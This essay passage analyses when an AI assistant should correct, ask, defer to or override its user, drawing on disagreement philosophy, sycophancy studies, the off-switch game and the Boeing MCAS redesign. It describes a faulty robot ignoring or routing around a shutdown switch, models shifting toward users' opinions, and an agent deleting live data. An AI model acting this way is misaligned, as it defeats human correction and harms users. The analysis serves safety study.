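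An assistant could guess h from who the user seems to be, and might lower its estimate because of spelling mistakes, an unfamiliar name or childish phrasing. But if a spelling mistake makes it treat a user who is right 99 percent of the time as one who is right 70 percent of the time, it will think it has an 89 percent chance of being right when the true figure is 16 percent. Even if the assistant used an accurate average for the user's group, it would wrongly correct the group's more knowledgeable members more often than the others.

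It is safer for the assistant to start from the claim and ask whether a person in the user's position could have seen the thing firsthand, and whether they have given details that someone guessing would be unlikely to know. A stated profession is relevant to questions within that profession, though anyone can claim one.

The assistant can also use the user's record in the conversation to estimate h, provided something other than the assistant's opinion has settled who was right. For example, the assistant might start with h at 70 percent and treat that estimate as equivalent to ten past answers, seven of them right. If a search or a test then confirms five of the user's claims, the record becomes twelve out of fifteen, and h rises to 80 percent.

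If the assistant counts five unsettled disagreements as five mistakes by the user, the record becomes seven out of fifteen and h falls to 47 percent. The assistant's confidence in the next dispute then rises from 89 to 96 percent, although it has learned nothing about who was right. The philosopher Elga (2007) illustrates this error in *Reflection and Disagreement* with two friends who judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the results. If one of them assumes after every disagreement that the other is probably mistaken, she will end up certain that she is the better judge merely by comparing their answers. Frequent disagreement shows that at least one of them is less accurate than they had thought, but it doesn't show which one.

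Elga does not say how to rate an adviser in the first place. He calls this a huge and difficult question that varies with the subject, and instead discusses what a person should do once they have a rating.

### Disagreement between equals

Most of the philosophical debate concerns epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* gives a standard example in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Their track records are equally good, and neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other. One gets $43 and the other $45. Even philosophers who generally favour standing firm tend to accept that neither friend should now be much more confident in their own figure than in the other's.

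Elga defends the equal weight view. Under this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before working on the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. For peers, that is 50 percent. The rule also covers advisers you rate above or below yourself. When there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the formula above gives exactly this probability.

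The prior judgement can take into account the circumstances of the dispute. If the friend calculates a share of $280 for a modest dinner and you calculate $28, you can still favour your own answer, because you would have expected in advance that an answer you found absurd was probably wrong. But if the friend finds your answer equally absurd, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, your confidence should return to 50 percent.

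Your prior judgement of how far to trust someone's opinion shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on the disputed question. Christensen makes this a separate principle, Independence. Without it, you could dismiss any number of experts who deny a claim by reasoning that the claim is true, so they must be wrong. Gemini 3 came close to a textbook violation when it rejected Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025 because it took the year to be 2024.

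Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started from. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One person reads it correctly and says 0.2, while a peer misreads it and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both move to 0.5, so the person who was right has to move as far as the one who was wrong. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two peers misread it as 0.7 and 0.9. They would meet at 0.8, and the view would apparently count that as reasonable simply because they had compared estimates.

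Christensen replies that the disagreement is only one piece of evidence, so a person can respond to it properly and still be unreasonable if they misread the rest. He also denies that giving a peer equal weight means averaging the two confidence levels. If you are 92 percent sure of something and learn that a peer has independently reached 91 percent, you should become more confident, since the peer's answer is further evidence for yours.

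Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should take other people's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because people can't be certain that their own reasoning was good, but the proof still counts as evidence. On Kelly's "total evidence view", the original evidence and other people's opinions both matter, and which matters more depends on how much there is of each.

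Some philosophers go further and hold that a person may sometimes keep their view when a peer disagrees. Kelly names Peter van Inwagen, Alvin Plantinga and Gideon Rosen among them, and finds one argument for this position persuasive. The same evidence may permit a range of reasonable opinions, so if you are 70 percent confident and a peer is slightly less so, neither of you has to change your opinion. That seems right for small differences on matters of judgement, but it is little help when one side counts three e's in "seventeen" and the other counts four.

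Independence also remains contested. Christensen (2018) acknowledges that several writers have argued against the idea itself, and one critical paper is titled *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary*.

### What survives when the two are not equals

An assistant and its user are rarely peers, because they differ in accuracy from subject to subject and each usually has information the other lacks. The even split therefore almost never applies, but much of the rest does.

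Elga has a separate rule for differences in information. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement completely, and she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, if an assistant has just found a recall notice for a drug, and a nurse who knows her ward well hasn't seen it, the assistant should consider what she would think after reading the notice rather than simply defer to her. The rule also works in reverse. When a user reports something from after the knowledge cutoff, the assistant has to consider what it would say with that information, since its old answer didn't take it into account.

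Kelly's point about the original evidence matters most when the assistant can inspect that evidence. In a dispute about a calculation or a line of code, the assistant can check the working, and a valid proof should outweigh a good deal of doubt. But if the dispute is about where the user is sitting, the user's word may be nearly all the evidence there is. Kelly accepts that a person who has only opinions to go on should decide based on them.

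An assistant that can't tell whether it is right can't follow the advice to stand firm only when it is. It also can't treat its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Christensen points out that you should become more confident in 43 if a friend arrives at it, but not because you arrived at it yourself. Husk's voice assistant repeated "three" several times, but repeating the answer did not check it.

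He also imagines a drug that impairs people's algebra without their noticing. Anyone with a 50 percent chance of having taken it should doubt their algebra, however clear it seems. A language model with a known weakness at counting letters is in much the same position whenever it counts them.

Independence requires an assistant to set aside more of its beliefs than people usually need to. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer on the subject because she thinks Beth is also wrong about related questions, such as whether people have souls. Elga allows this, so his view doesn't require people to give up all their controversial opinions. But an assistant whose information ends in 2024 will think that a user in 2025 is wrong about the year, the president, the latest phone and the news. By Ann's standard the user would seem very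 unreliable, though all of these apparent errors come from one mistake the assistant made. When it judges the user's reliability, the assistant should set aside everything that depends on the same old information, not just the claim in dispute.

The assistant's sense that a claim is absurd is evidence against the claim only if true claims of that kind rarely seem absurd. An answer of $280 for one person's share of a modest dinner bill is good evidence of a slip, since true shares are rarely that large. But a report that a president has been captured would seem just as incredible to a model with an earlier training cutoff whether or not it happened, so the model's disbelief isn't evidence that the report is false.

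The number of people who agree matters only if they reached their views separately, a point Kelly also stresses. A second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, so its agreement adds little. A different model trained on much of the same text may add only a little more.

### How far a user's opinion moves a model

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured how models change their probabilities when a user states an opinion. They used three kinds of questions with no certain answer: how a partly finished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each model gave a probability after seeing a piece of evidence, then gave another after a prompt in which either a named third person or the user ("I believe") predicted the outcome.

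As in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the other person serves as a comparison. Atwell and colleagues treat any extra movement towards the user as sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. The first three columns below are their averages, which don't add up exactly. The last column, calculated from the formula for two answers, shows how accurate the user would have to be to justify the whole shift, if the user's opinion were independent of what the model already knew.

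| Model | Shift for a third person | Shift for the user | Extra shift for the user over a third person | User accuracy that would justify the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 54% |

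Every model moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third person's. In the two small Llama models, this difference accounts for the entire shift, whereas most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion. Nothing in the questions suggested that the user knew more than the third person, so the extra shift looks like partiality.

The models did not necessarily trust users too much. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted about as much as it should for a user who is right 54 percent of the time. For an independent user who is right 70 percent of the time, the correct shift would be 0.85, and only the smallest model exceeded that. The users in these prompts may have had no evidence of their own, in which case a small shift was appropriate. But the same small shift would be a serious mistake if the user were describing their own kitchen.

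The figures also depend on how the models are questioned. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the smallest Llama model's extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

A second measure compares each stated probability with the one that Bayes' rule requires. The researchers ask the model for its prior probability of the outcome and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome does or doesn't occur. Suppose the prior is 40 percent, and the model assigns the evidence a 60 percent chance if the outcome occurs and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. Its probability after seeing the evidence should be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18), or 57 percent. The model has over-updated if it answers 70 percent and under-updated if it answers 50.

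GPT-4o mini's average error rose by about 10 percentage points when it had already over-updated and the user's opinion pushed it further, and fell by about 10 when it had under-updated and the opinion pushed it up. Over all cases, the error fell by about one point, so the overall average doesn't reflect these larger changes. The other models showed the same pattern, though the sizes of the changes differed.

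Half of this result is true by definition, since a probability that is already too high moves further from the target when it rises. When the probability started too low, the fall in error wasn't guaranteed, because the models could have overshot. Atwell and colleagues call this improvement accidental, saying the models were right for the wrong reason.

The standard also gives no weight to the user's opinion when it sets the target probability from the evidence, which matters when the user is right. A model that sensibly moved towards a well-informed user's view would therefore score as less rational if it moved past the target. The measure can show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but not how much a particular user's opinion should change them.

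As one remedy, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama to give the probabilities that best fitted Bayes' rule, whether or not anyone had stated an opinion. Its extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its shift for a third person rose from about zero to 0.66. The model mostly stopped favouring the user but began to follow other people. A second training method rewarded the more consistent of two answers and left an extra shift of 0.41 and a third-person shift of 0.29.

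### Errors that a second look misses

If an assistant rechecks its answer after a user objects and still finds nothing wrong, it may feel entitled to more confidence. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about this.

Researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and made four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in all. Each version had one planted fault, which reversed cause and effect, flipped a logical condition, replaced a key name, or left out a crucial detail. In one example, they removed the words that limited a database command to deleting inactive users, so it would have deleted everyone.

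Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback from a user. Gemini 3 Flash removed the planted fault 86.3 percent of the time by itself and 95.6 percent of the time when the feedback explained the fix. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 49.2 to 80.8 percent. (The paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 percent for Qwen, while its table has the higher pair.)

Vaguer feedback helped less. When it named the problem but not the solution, the two models succeeded 92.8 and 65.9 percent of the time. When it said only that something was wrong, they succeeded 89.7 and 59.5 percent of the time. Even a bare objection therefore helped somewhat, but every answer in this test was faulty, so the models had no right answers to abandon. The "Are you sure?" tests show that the same kind of objection can lead a model to give up a right answer.

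The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The success rate rose from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted faults. A model judged whether each revision had dealt with the feedback, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A revision could also deal with the feedback and still be wrong, because the user may have been mistaken.

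More surprisingly, a stronger model often failed to recognise a correction that had already been made. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the 205 planted-fault cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the answer with feedback and failed without it. They showed both versions to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which was better. It chose the corrected version 54.6 percent of the time, and otherwise called a tie or preferred the version that still contained the fault. In the corresponding cases from real conversations, it chose the version that had dealt with the feedback 34 percent of the time, though the caveat about the weak human check applies here too.

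Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers written by Qwen, one corrected and one not, to test whether faults that were hard to fix were also hard to recognise. It picked the corrected answer 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2 percent of the time when it had needed feedback. So the faults a model has trouble fixing on its own overlap with those it has trouble recognising as a judge.

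This experiment can't give a value for h, since the simulated users were right by design. Their feedback also concerned faults that anyone with the right expertise could have found. The researchers filtered the real conversations to remove feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a user's remark that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. A model classified about half of the feedback as this kind, and removing it probably removed much of what only the user could know.

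The assistant's blind spots limit how much confidence it should gain from rechecking its own answer. Suppose the assistant and the user are equally reliable, so that a disagreement leaves the assistant 50 percent confident in its answer. It rechecks the question and gets the same answer. If it would repeat a right answer 98 percent of the time and a wrong one 80 percent of the time, its confidence should rise only to 55 percent. If instead a calculator that is right 999 times in 1,000 on such questions gives the same answer, its confidence should rise to 99.9 percent.

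## When to correct, ask, defer or override

An assistant that knows how likely it is to be right still has to decide what to do. Being 90 percent sure is enough to tell a user that a film has already come out, but not nearly enough to delete a folder they asked it to keep.

### How sure the assistant has to be

Suppose the assistant has a probability p of being right, after allowing for the fact that the user disagrees. G is what the user gains if the assistant goes against their word and is right, and L is what they lose if it does so and is wrong, both compared with doing as they said. Going against the user pays on average only if

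p × G > (1−p) × L

which is the same as p being greater than L ÷ (G + L). The threshold is 50 percent when the gain and the loss are equal, 80 percent when the loss is four times the gain, and 99 percent when it is 99 times the gain. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests come from the same calculation, with the penalty for a wrong answer as the loss.

An override exposes the user to the whole gain and the whole loss. A remark changes something only if the user accepts it. If they accept a share a of the assistant's true corrections and a share f of its false ones, speaking up pays when p is greater than

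fL ÷ (aG + fL)

The table uses a gain of 10 and a loss of 40. The 35 percent acceptance rate is how often physicians in the CORA study gave up a right answer when the assistant contradicted it. The other acceptance rates are made up.

| What the assistant does | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the user | No choice | No choice | 80% |
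| Corrects a user who accepts everything equally often | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Corrects a user who can judge the matter fairly well | 80% | 35% | 64% |
| Corrects a user who can easily check | 80% | 5% | 20% |

An assistant needs less confidence to correct a user than to override one, but only because users can reject some false corrections. If a user can't tell a true correction from a false one, the assistant should be as sure before correcting as before overriding. Corrections also take time to read, so some errors are too small to mention even when the assistant is certain.

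Making an action reversible lowers the loss. If the assistant moves a folder to the recycle bin instead of erasing it, a loss of 40 might shrink to 5, and the threshold for overriding would fall to 33 percent. Overriding someone at 34 percent would still be odd, since the assistant could ask instead. Even if the result is good, the user has lost a choice and may stop trusting the assistant, so a sensible figure for L has to include both harms.

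### Asking and checking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out when a program should ask the user. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Suppose the outcomes have these values for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1:

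| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants the calendar is p, opening it is worth p on average, asking is worth 0.9p + 0.6(1−p), and doing nothing is worth 0.4p + 0.8(1−p). The program does best by doing nothing when p is below 29 percent, asking when p is between 29 and 86 percent, and opening the calendar when p is above 86 percent. If it couldn't ask, it would open the calendar when p is above 57 percent.

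These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for opening it should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent that isn't sure which files its user wants deleted could list the candidates and delete nothing. This limits the damage without requiring the agent to know exactly where it has gone wrong.

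*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. The paper's assistant lists several things the user might mean and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks the question only if that improvement is worth the user's time.

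On a household planning task, this method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the simulated user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it used about a fifth as many questions. It also did somewhat better than always asking. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, the method often estimated no benefit from asking. Skipping the question makes sense for a summary the user can send back, but not for an email, which can't be corrected once it is sent.

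In this method, the assistant simulates the user's answers from its own list of possible intentions. If a false belief has kept the user's real intention off the list, the simulated user will never give the answer that would reveal the mistake, so the question will look less useful than it is.

Ordinary models tend to ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer. It also cites a test in which agents tended to make up missing details. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may make a model more confident in its first interpretation, but the finding can't show whether this is why the agents asked less.

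A simple remedy is to make a model ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) argues that such thresholds work badly outside the task they were set for, because the consequences of an error and the burden of a question both vary. The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that how an interruption affects people's work depends on when it comes.

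Checking uses the assistant's time instead of the user's. In a case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that can meet a deadline it hasn't been told. It can search a packet of six documents for a fee, or ask a person who may not be available. The researchers varied the search fee and how often the person was available, since the better choice depends on both. A search is usually the obvious first step when the dispute is about a public fact, but it helps little when only the user knows the answer.

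### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. It tries to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to them.

Say the action is worth +10 with probability p and −40 otherwise, and the person will veto it if it is bad. Switching off is worth nothing. Then

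- acting at once is worth 10p − 40(1−p)
- waiting for the person's answer is worth 10p, because the bad cases now bring 0

At p = 0.9, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9. In general, waiting is worth 40(1−p) more, which is the average loss that a veto prevents. This amount is never negative, so a robot that trusts the person's judgement always does at least as well by waiting, however confident it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the robot might have about the action's value.

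In practice, asking lowers the payoff. If the reduction is 1, waiting beats acting only while 40(1−p) is greater than 1, so the robot stops asking and acts once p exceeds 0.975. If p is below 0.1, it should switch itself off without asking, because the action is too unlikely to be good to justify the question.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the robot's estimate a subjective belief, and nothing in the game ensures that it is accurate. Suppose the robot puts p at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.7. At 0.99, acting is worth 9.5 and asking 8.9, so the robot acts. At 0.7, acting is worth −5 and asking 6, so the robot's overconfidence makes it skip a question worth 11 more than acting.

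People also make mistakes when they answer. If the person wrongly vetoes one good action in ten and lets one bad action in ten through, waiting at p = 0.9 is worth 7.7 instead of 9. The robot should then stop asking above about 0.946 if a question reduces the payoff by 1, and above 0.973 even if it doesn't reduce the payoff. If the person answers at random, waiting is worth only half as much as acting at p = 0.9, so the robot shouldn't wait at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

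For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they express the trade-off in one formula:

benefit of waiting = variance × responsiveness − |average value| × chance of being overruled

The variance measures how unsure the robot is about the action's value. Responsiveness is how steeply the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value. The last term is the robot's expected loss if the person's decisions were unrelated to the action's value. An overconfident robot sets the variance too low, so it underestimates the benefit of waiting.

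The game is mainly about uncertainty over what a person wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what the person wanted could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact the person had. The driving assistant with the old map is in that position and may see no reason to ask.

### Errors in a part of the model that the robot never doubts

Making the assistant less sure of itself is not always enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why, using a game in which a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky option's value and tells the robot what to do.

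Nine robots in ten work properly. The tenth has a sign error in its program, so it calculates the −50 as +54. It values the risky option at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person says. The faulty program and the −50 coincide in 5 percent of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the person's average outcome. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy can make that average positive.

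An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the switch. It is properly uncertain about whether the person's situation is the good or the bad one, and it uses orders as evidence about that. But its error is in the values it assigns to the two situations, and it treats those values as certain.

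Carey then changes the program so that the robot always obeys a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe option first and switch off any robot that disobeys. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This protection holds as long as the shutdown code works, whatever the robot believes.

It fails if the robot can reach its goal by a path that avoids the off switch. The faulty robot takes that path, and the average loss is 2.5 again. A large reward for shutting down would lead the working robots to shut down too, so the person would gain nothing. Giving the robot the same reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch even slightly increases it. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from everything else, in a robot with no reason to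 get around it.

He also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test for a wrong model would miss. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it will predict every order correctly and then carry out the bad action. The PocketOS agent may have made a similar error when it mistook a volume of live data for a test copy.

The numbers in these games are invented, so the games show that such failures can happen but not how often. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli and colleagues and Carey over whether it is good or bad that such robots judge for themselves what a shutdown order means. The answer depends largely on how likely the model is to be wrong, because an off switch is meant for those cases.

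### Relying less on the assistant's own confidence

The threshold for overriding, the value of a question and the value of a search all depend on p, which the assistant supplies. If its confidence is misplaced, all three calculations go wrong in the same direction. Training for calibration helps, but even a well-calibrated assistant is sometimes confident and wrong.

Fresh evidence can correct a mistaken p, as a web search did for Gemini 3, but the assistant may not look for it. In the example above, a robot with a confidence of 0.99 values a perfect check at 40 × 0.01, or 0.4. That is less than the penalty of 1 for checking, so it doesn't check. At the true probability of 0.7, the check would save 12 compared with acting at once. So the decision to check can't depend only on the assistant's confidence. A developer can require a search whenever a user reports a recent event, or make an agent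 confirm that a folder exists before it moves files there.

The assistant could also replace its feeling of certainty with its track record on that type of question. If tests and searches have settled forty past disputes about addresses, and the assistant was right in twelve, it should start the next one with 30 percent confidence that it is right, however sure it feels. LookOut similarly kept learning from whether users opened the calendar after reading a message, so it judged its guesses by what users did.

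Such records are too short for the riskiest decisions. An assistant that was right in twenty disputes out of twenty could still have an error rate of about 14 percent. It would need to be right in about 120 disputes in a row before anyone could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 2.5 percent. Developers could pool the records of many users, but an average may hide a type of question on which the assistant does badly. Old records also become unreliable when the world changes. A model that was nearly always right about current prices just after its knowledge cutoff may be wrong about most of them two years later.

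A second source helps if it doesn't share the assistant's errors. The user is often such a source, though the assistant may not treat them as one. If the assistant and the second source disagree, the cautious response is to stop and find out why, which does little harm if the action can wait.

The remaining option is to limit what the assistant can do, however confident it is. Carey's shutdown code works this way, as does a hosting service that won't delete a volume until its owner confirms. These limits sometimes block an assistant that is right, but they are the only one of the four protections that doesn't require anyone to suspect an error at the time.

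### What Boeing changed after two crashes

Two plane crashes show what can happen without a second source or such limits. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, was conventional automation, not AI. It didn't learn from data or estimate what the pilots wanted or how likely it was to be right. But it acted against the pilots on a false reading, and official investigators have described in detail what went wrong and how Boeing fixed it.

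The American aviation regulator explains MCAS in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). The plane has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply into the oncoming air, the control column could feel lighter to the pilot than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

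The original MCAS read this angle from one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset the system. If the false reading persisted, MCAS gave another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, so the commands could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up.

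On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Someone had miscalibrated the plane's replacement sensor during an earlier repair. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The trade press article *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, from Leeham News, says that the Lion Air pilots lost control after they and MCAS had pushed in opposite directions 24 times. According to the article, the reset rule was the main reason MCAS became a serious hazard.

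The FAA was reviewing a plane it had certified, so its account needs some outside support. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes Indonesia's final accident report, which also lists the single sensor and the repeated activations among the contributing factors. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on both.

The redesign addressed each fault separately. The last column of the table suggests how a developer could apply the same idea to an assistant.

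| Fault | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | Acted on a single sensor | Compares two sensors and won't use a reading if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Compare with a source outside the model before acting against the user |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after each pilot reset | Acts once, and not again until the angle has returned to normal | Don't repeat an action that the user has undone |
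| Too much power | Commands could add up beyond what the pilots could counter | Stops while the pilots can still control the plane with the column | Keep each action small enough for the user to reverse |
| Hidden disagreement | The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on planes with an optional indicator | The warning works on every plane | Tell the user when sources conflict |

The rule about repetition is the most relevant to an assistant whose user objects. When a pilot keeps pulling the nose up, that is evidence that the reading is wrong. The original software used the pilot's action only as a signal to start again. Husk's voice assistant responded in much the same way to his objections about the number of e's in "seventeen", though nothing depended on the answer.

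The FAA also required that safety after a foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the pilots respond. By the same principle, the user's ability to stop a fast software agent wouldn't justify giving it unlimited powers. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Business Today's headline.

One drawback of comparing sensors is that the plane goes without MCAS when they disagree. Boeing could accept that because MCAS matters mainly in situations that airliners normally avoid, but an assistant that stopped working whenever its sources disagreed might be useless for many ordinary jobs. Two sensors can also fail in the same way, in which case comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

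### What too much deference costs

Deferring too often can make an assistant less useful. In the off-switch example, an assistant that is rightly 99 percent sure loses 0.6 points every time it asks, or 600 over a thousand decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in their simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Making it less certain than that gives people more control but makes it less useful to them, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

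Obeying can also be dangerous. If a user tells an agent to wipe a drive, and the agent has just found that the drive holds their only backup, it would be wrong to comply silently. The agent can decline and say why, which is milder than an override because it doesn't substitute another action. The user can then check the drive, explain that there is another copy, or insist. An instruction repeated after a clear warning is stronger evidence than the first one, and it should carry more weight when the loss would fall only on the person giving it. But declining can also cause harm. For example, a self-driving car endangers its passenger if it stops on a motorway because its route might be wrong.

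Deferring to a user who is wrong about a fact is more common and less dramatic. The assistant may know the user is wrong and still fail to make that clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), by researchers at the University of Washington and five other institutions, tested seven models in five languages with ordinary requests that contained false statements. In some, a student asked for search terms related to the statement. In others, a professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of responses, so about a third contained no correction.

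Much of the pushback was hard to notice. A model might call a false statement "an oversimplification" or introduce the truth with "however". The average response was 46.7 lines long, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. In 29.4 percent of responses, the model also praised the statement or partly agreed with it, usually before pushing back. Models were less likely to push back when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

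The researchers then showed some of these responses to 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only responses that plainly called the statement wrong reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7 percent of the time after indirect pushback and 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit refutation. For German speakers, the figures were 28.6 and 43.8 percent.

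By contrast, the Chinese speakers reliably gave lower ratings only to responses that began with agreement and then pushed back indirectly. These speakers had more formal education on average and saw a different set of statements, so the study can't establish whether language caused the difference. With only five statements per language, the exact percentages could also change a good deal with other topics. Participants were asked to pick search terms, and many may not have been looking for a correction. That makes the result more relevant to everyday use, where people who have misunderstood something rarely expect to be corrected.

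Whether hedging a correction does more good than harm depends on how confident the assistant is. The user described earlier accepts 80 percent of true corrections and 35 percent of false ones. Suppose hedging lowers these figures to 40 and 10 percent, and that accepting a true correction gains the user 10 while accepting a false one loses 40. At 90 percent confidence, a plain correction is worth 5.8 on average and a hedged one 3.2. At 60 percent, the plain correction is worth −0.8 and the hedged one 0.8. Under these made-up rates, hedging is better only when the assistant's confidence is below about 71 percent.

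An assistant can say clearly what it disputes and still admit doubt, as in "I think that date is wrong, though I'm only about 70 percent sure." This is especially clear at the start of a reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* didn't test corrections of this kind, so their effect on users is uncertain.

The researchers found that when they made each response begin with "Wait a minute", the models challenged more of the false statements, but some models also challenged more of the true ones. Making an assistant more willing to correct its users therefore has the same problem as making it more willing to resist them, unless it also gets better at telling who is right.

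### Choosing a response

The table combines the thresholds with the limits that apply regardless of confidence. High confidence means p is above the threshold for the given response. The rules come from simple models, small experiments and one aviation case, so developers would need to test them on real disputes before relying on them.

| Assistant's confidence | Stakes | Can the user undo it? | Who is better placed to know | Response | Example |
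|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Low | Yes | The user | Do as asked | Which seat they prefer |
| Low | Low | Yes | Unclear | Make a guess that is easy to change | How long a summary should be |
| Low | High | Yes or no | Unclear | Check if a source can settle it, and otherwise ask | A deadline that nobody has stated |
| High | Low | Yes | The assistant | Correct the user in one plain sentence and carry on | A misremembered date |
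| High | High | Yes | The assistant | Correct the user first, give the reason and let them decide | A wrong formula in a budget |
| High | Any | Yes or no | Whoever has newer information | Search before contradicting the user | News from after the knowledge cutoff |
| High | High | No | The user, or unclear | Get evidence from outside the model, then ask the user to confirm | Deleting a storage volume |
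| High, after an independent check | High, with danger to someone | No | The assistant | Decline and explain, and override only within limits set in advance | A toddler who wants to switch off a moving car |
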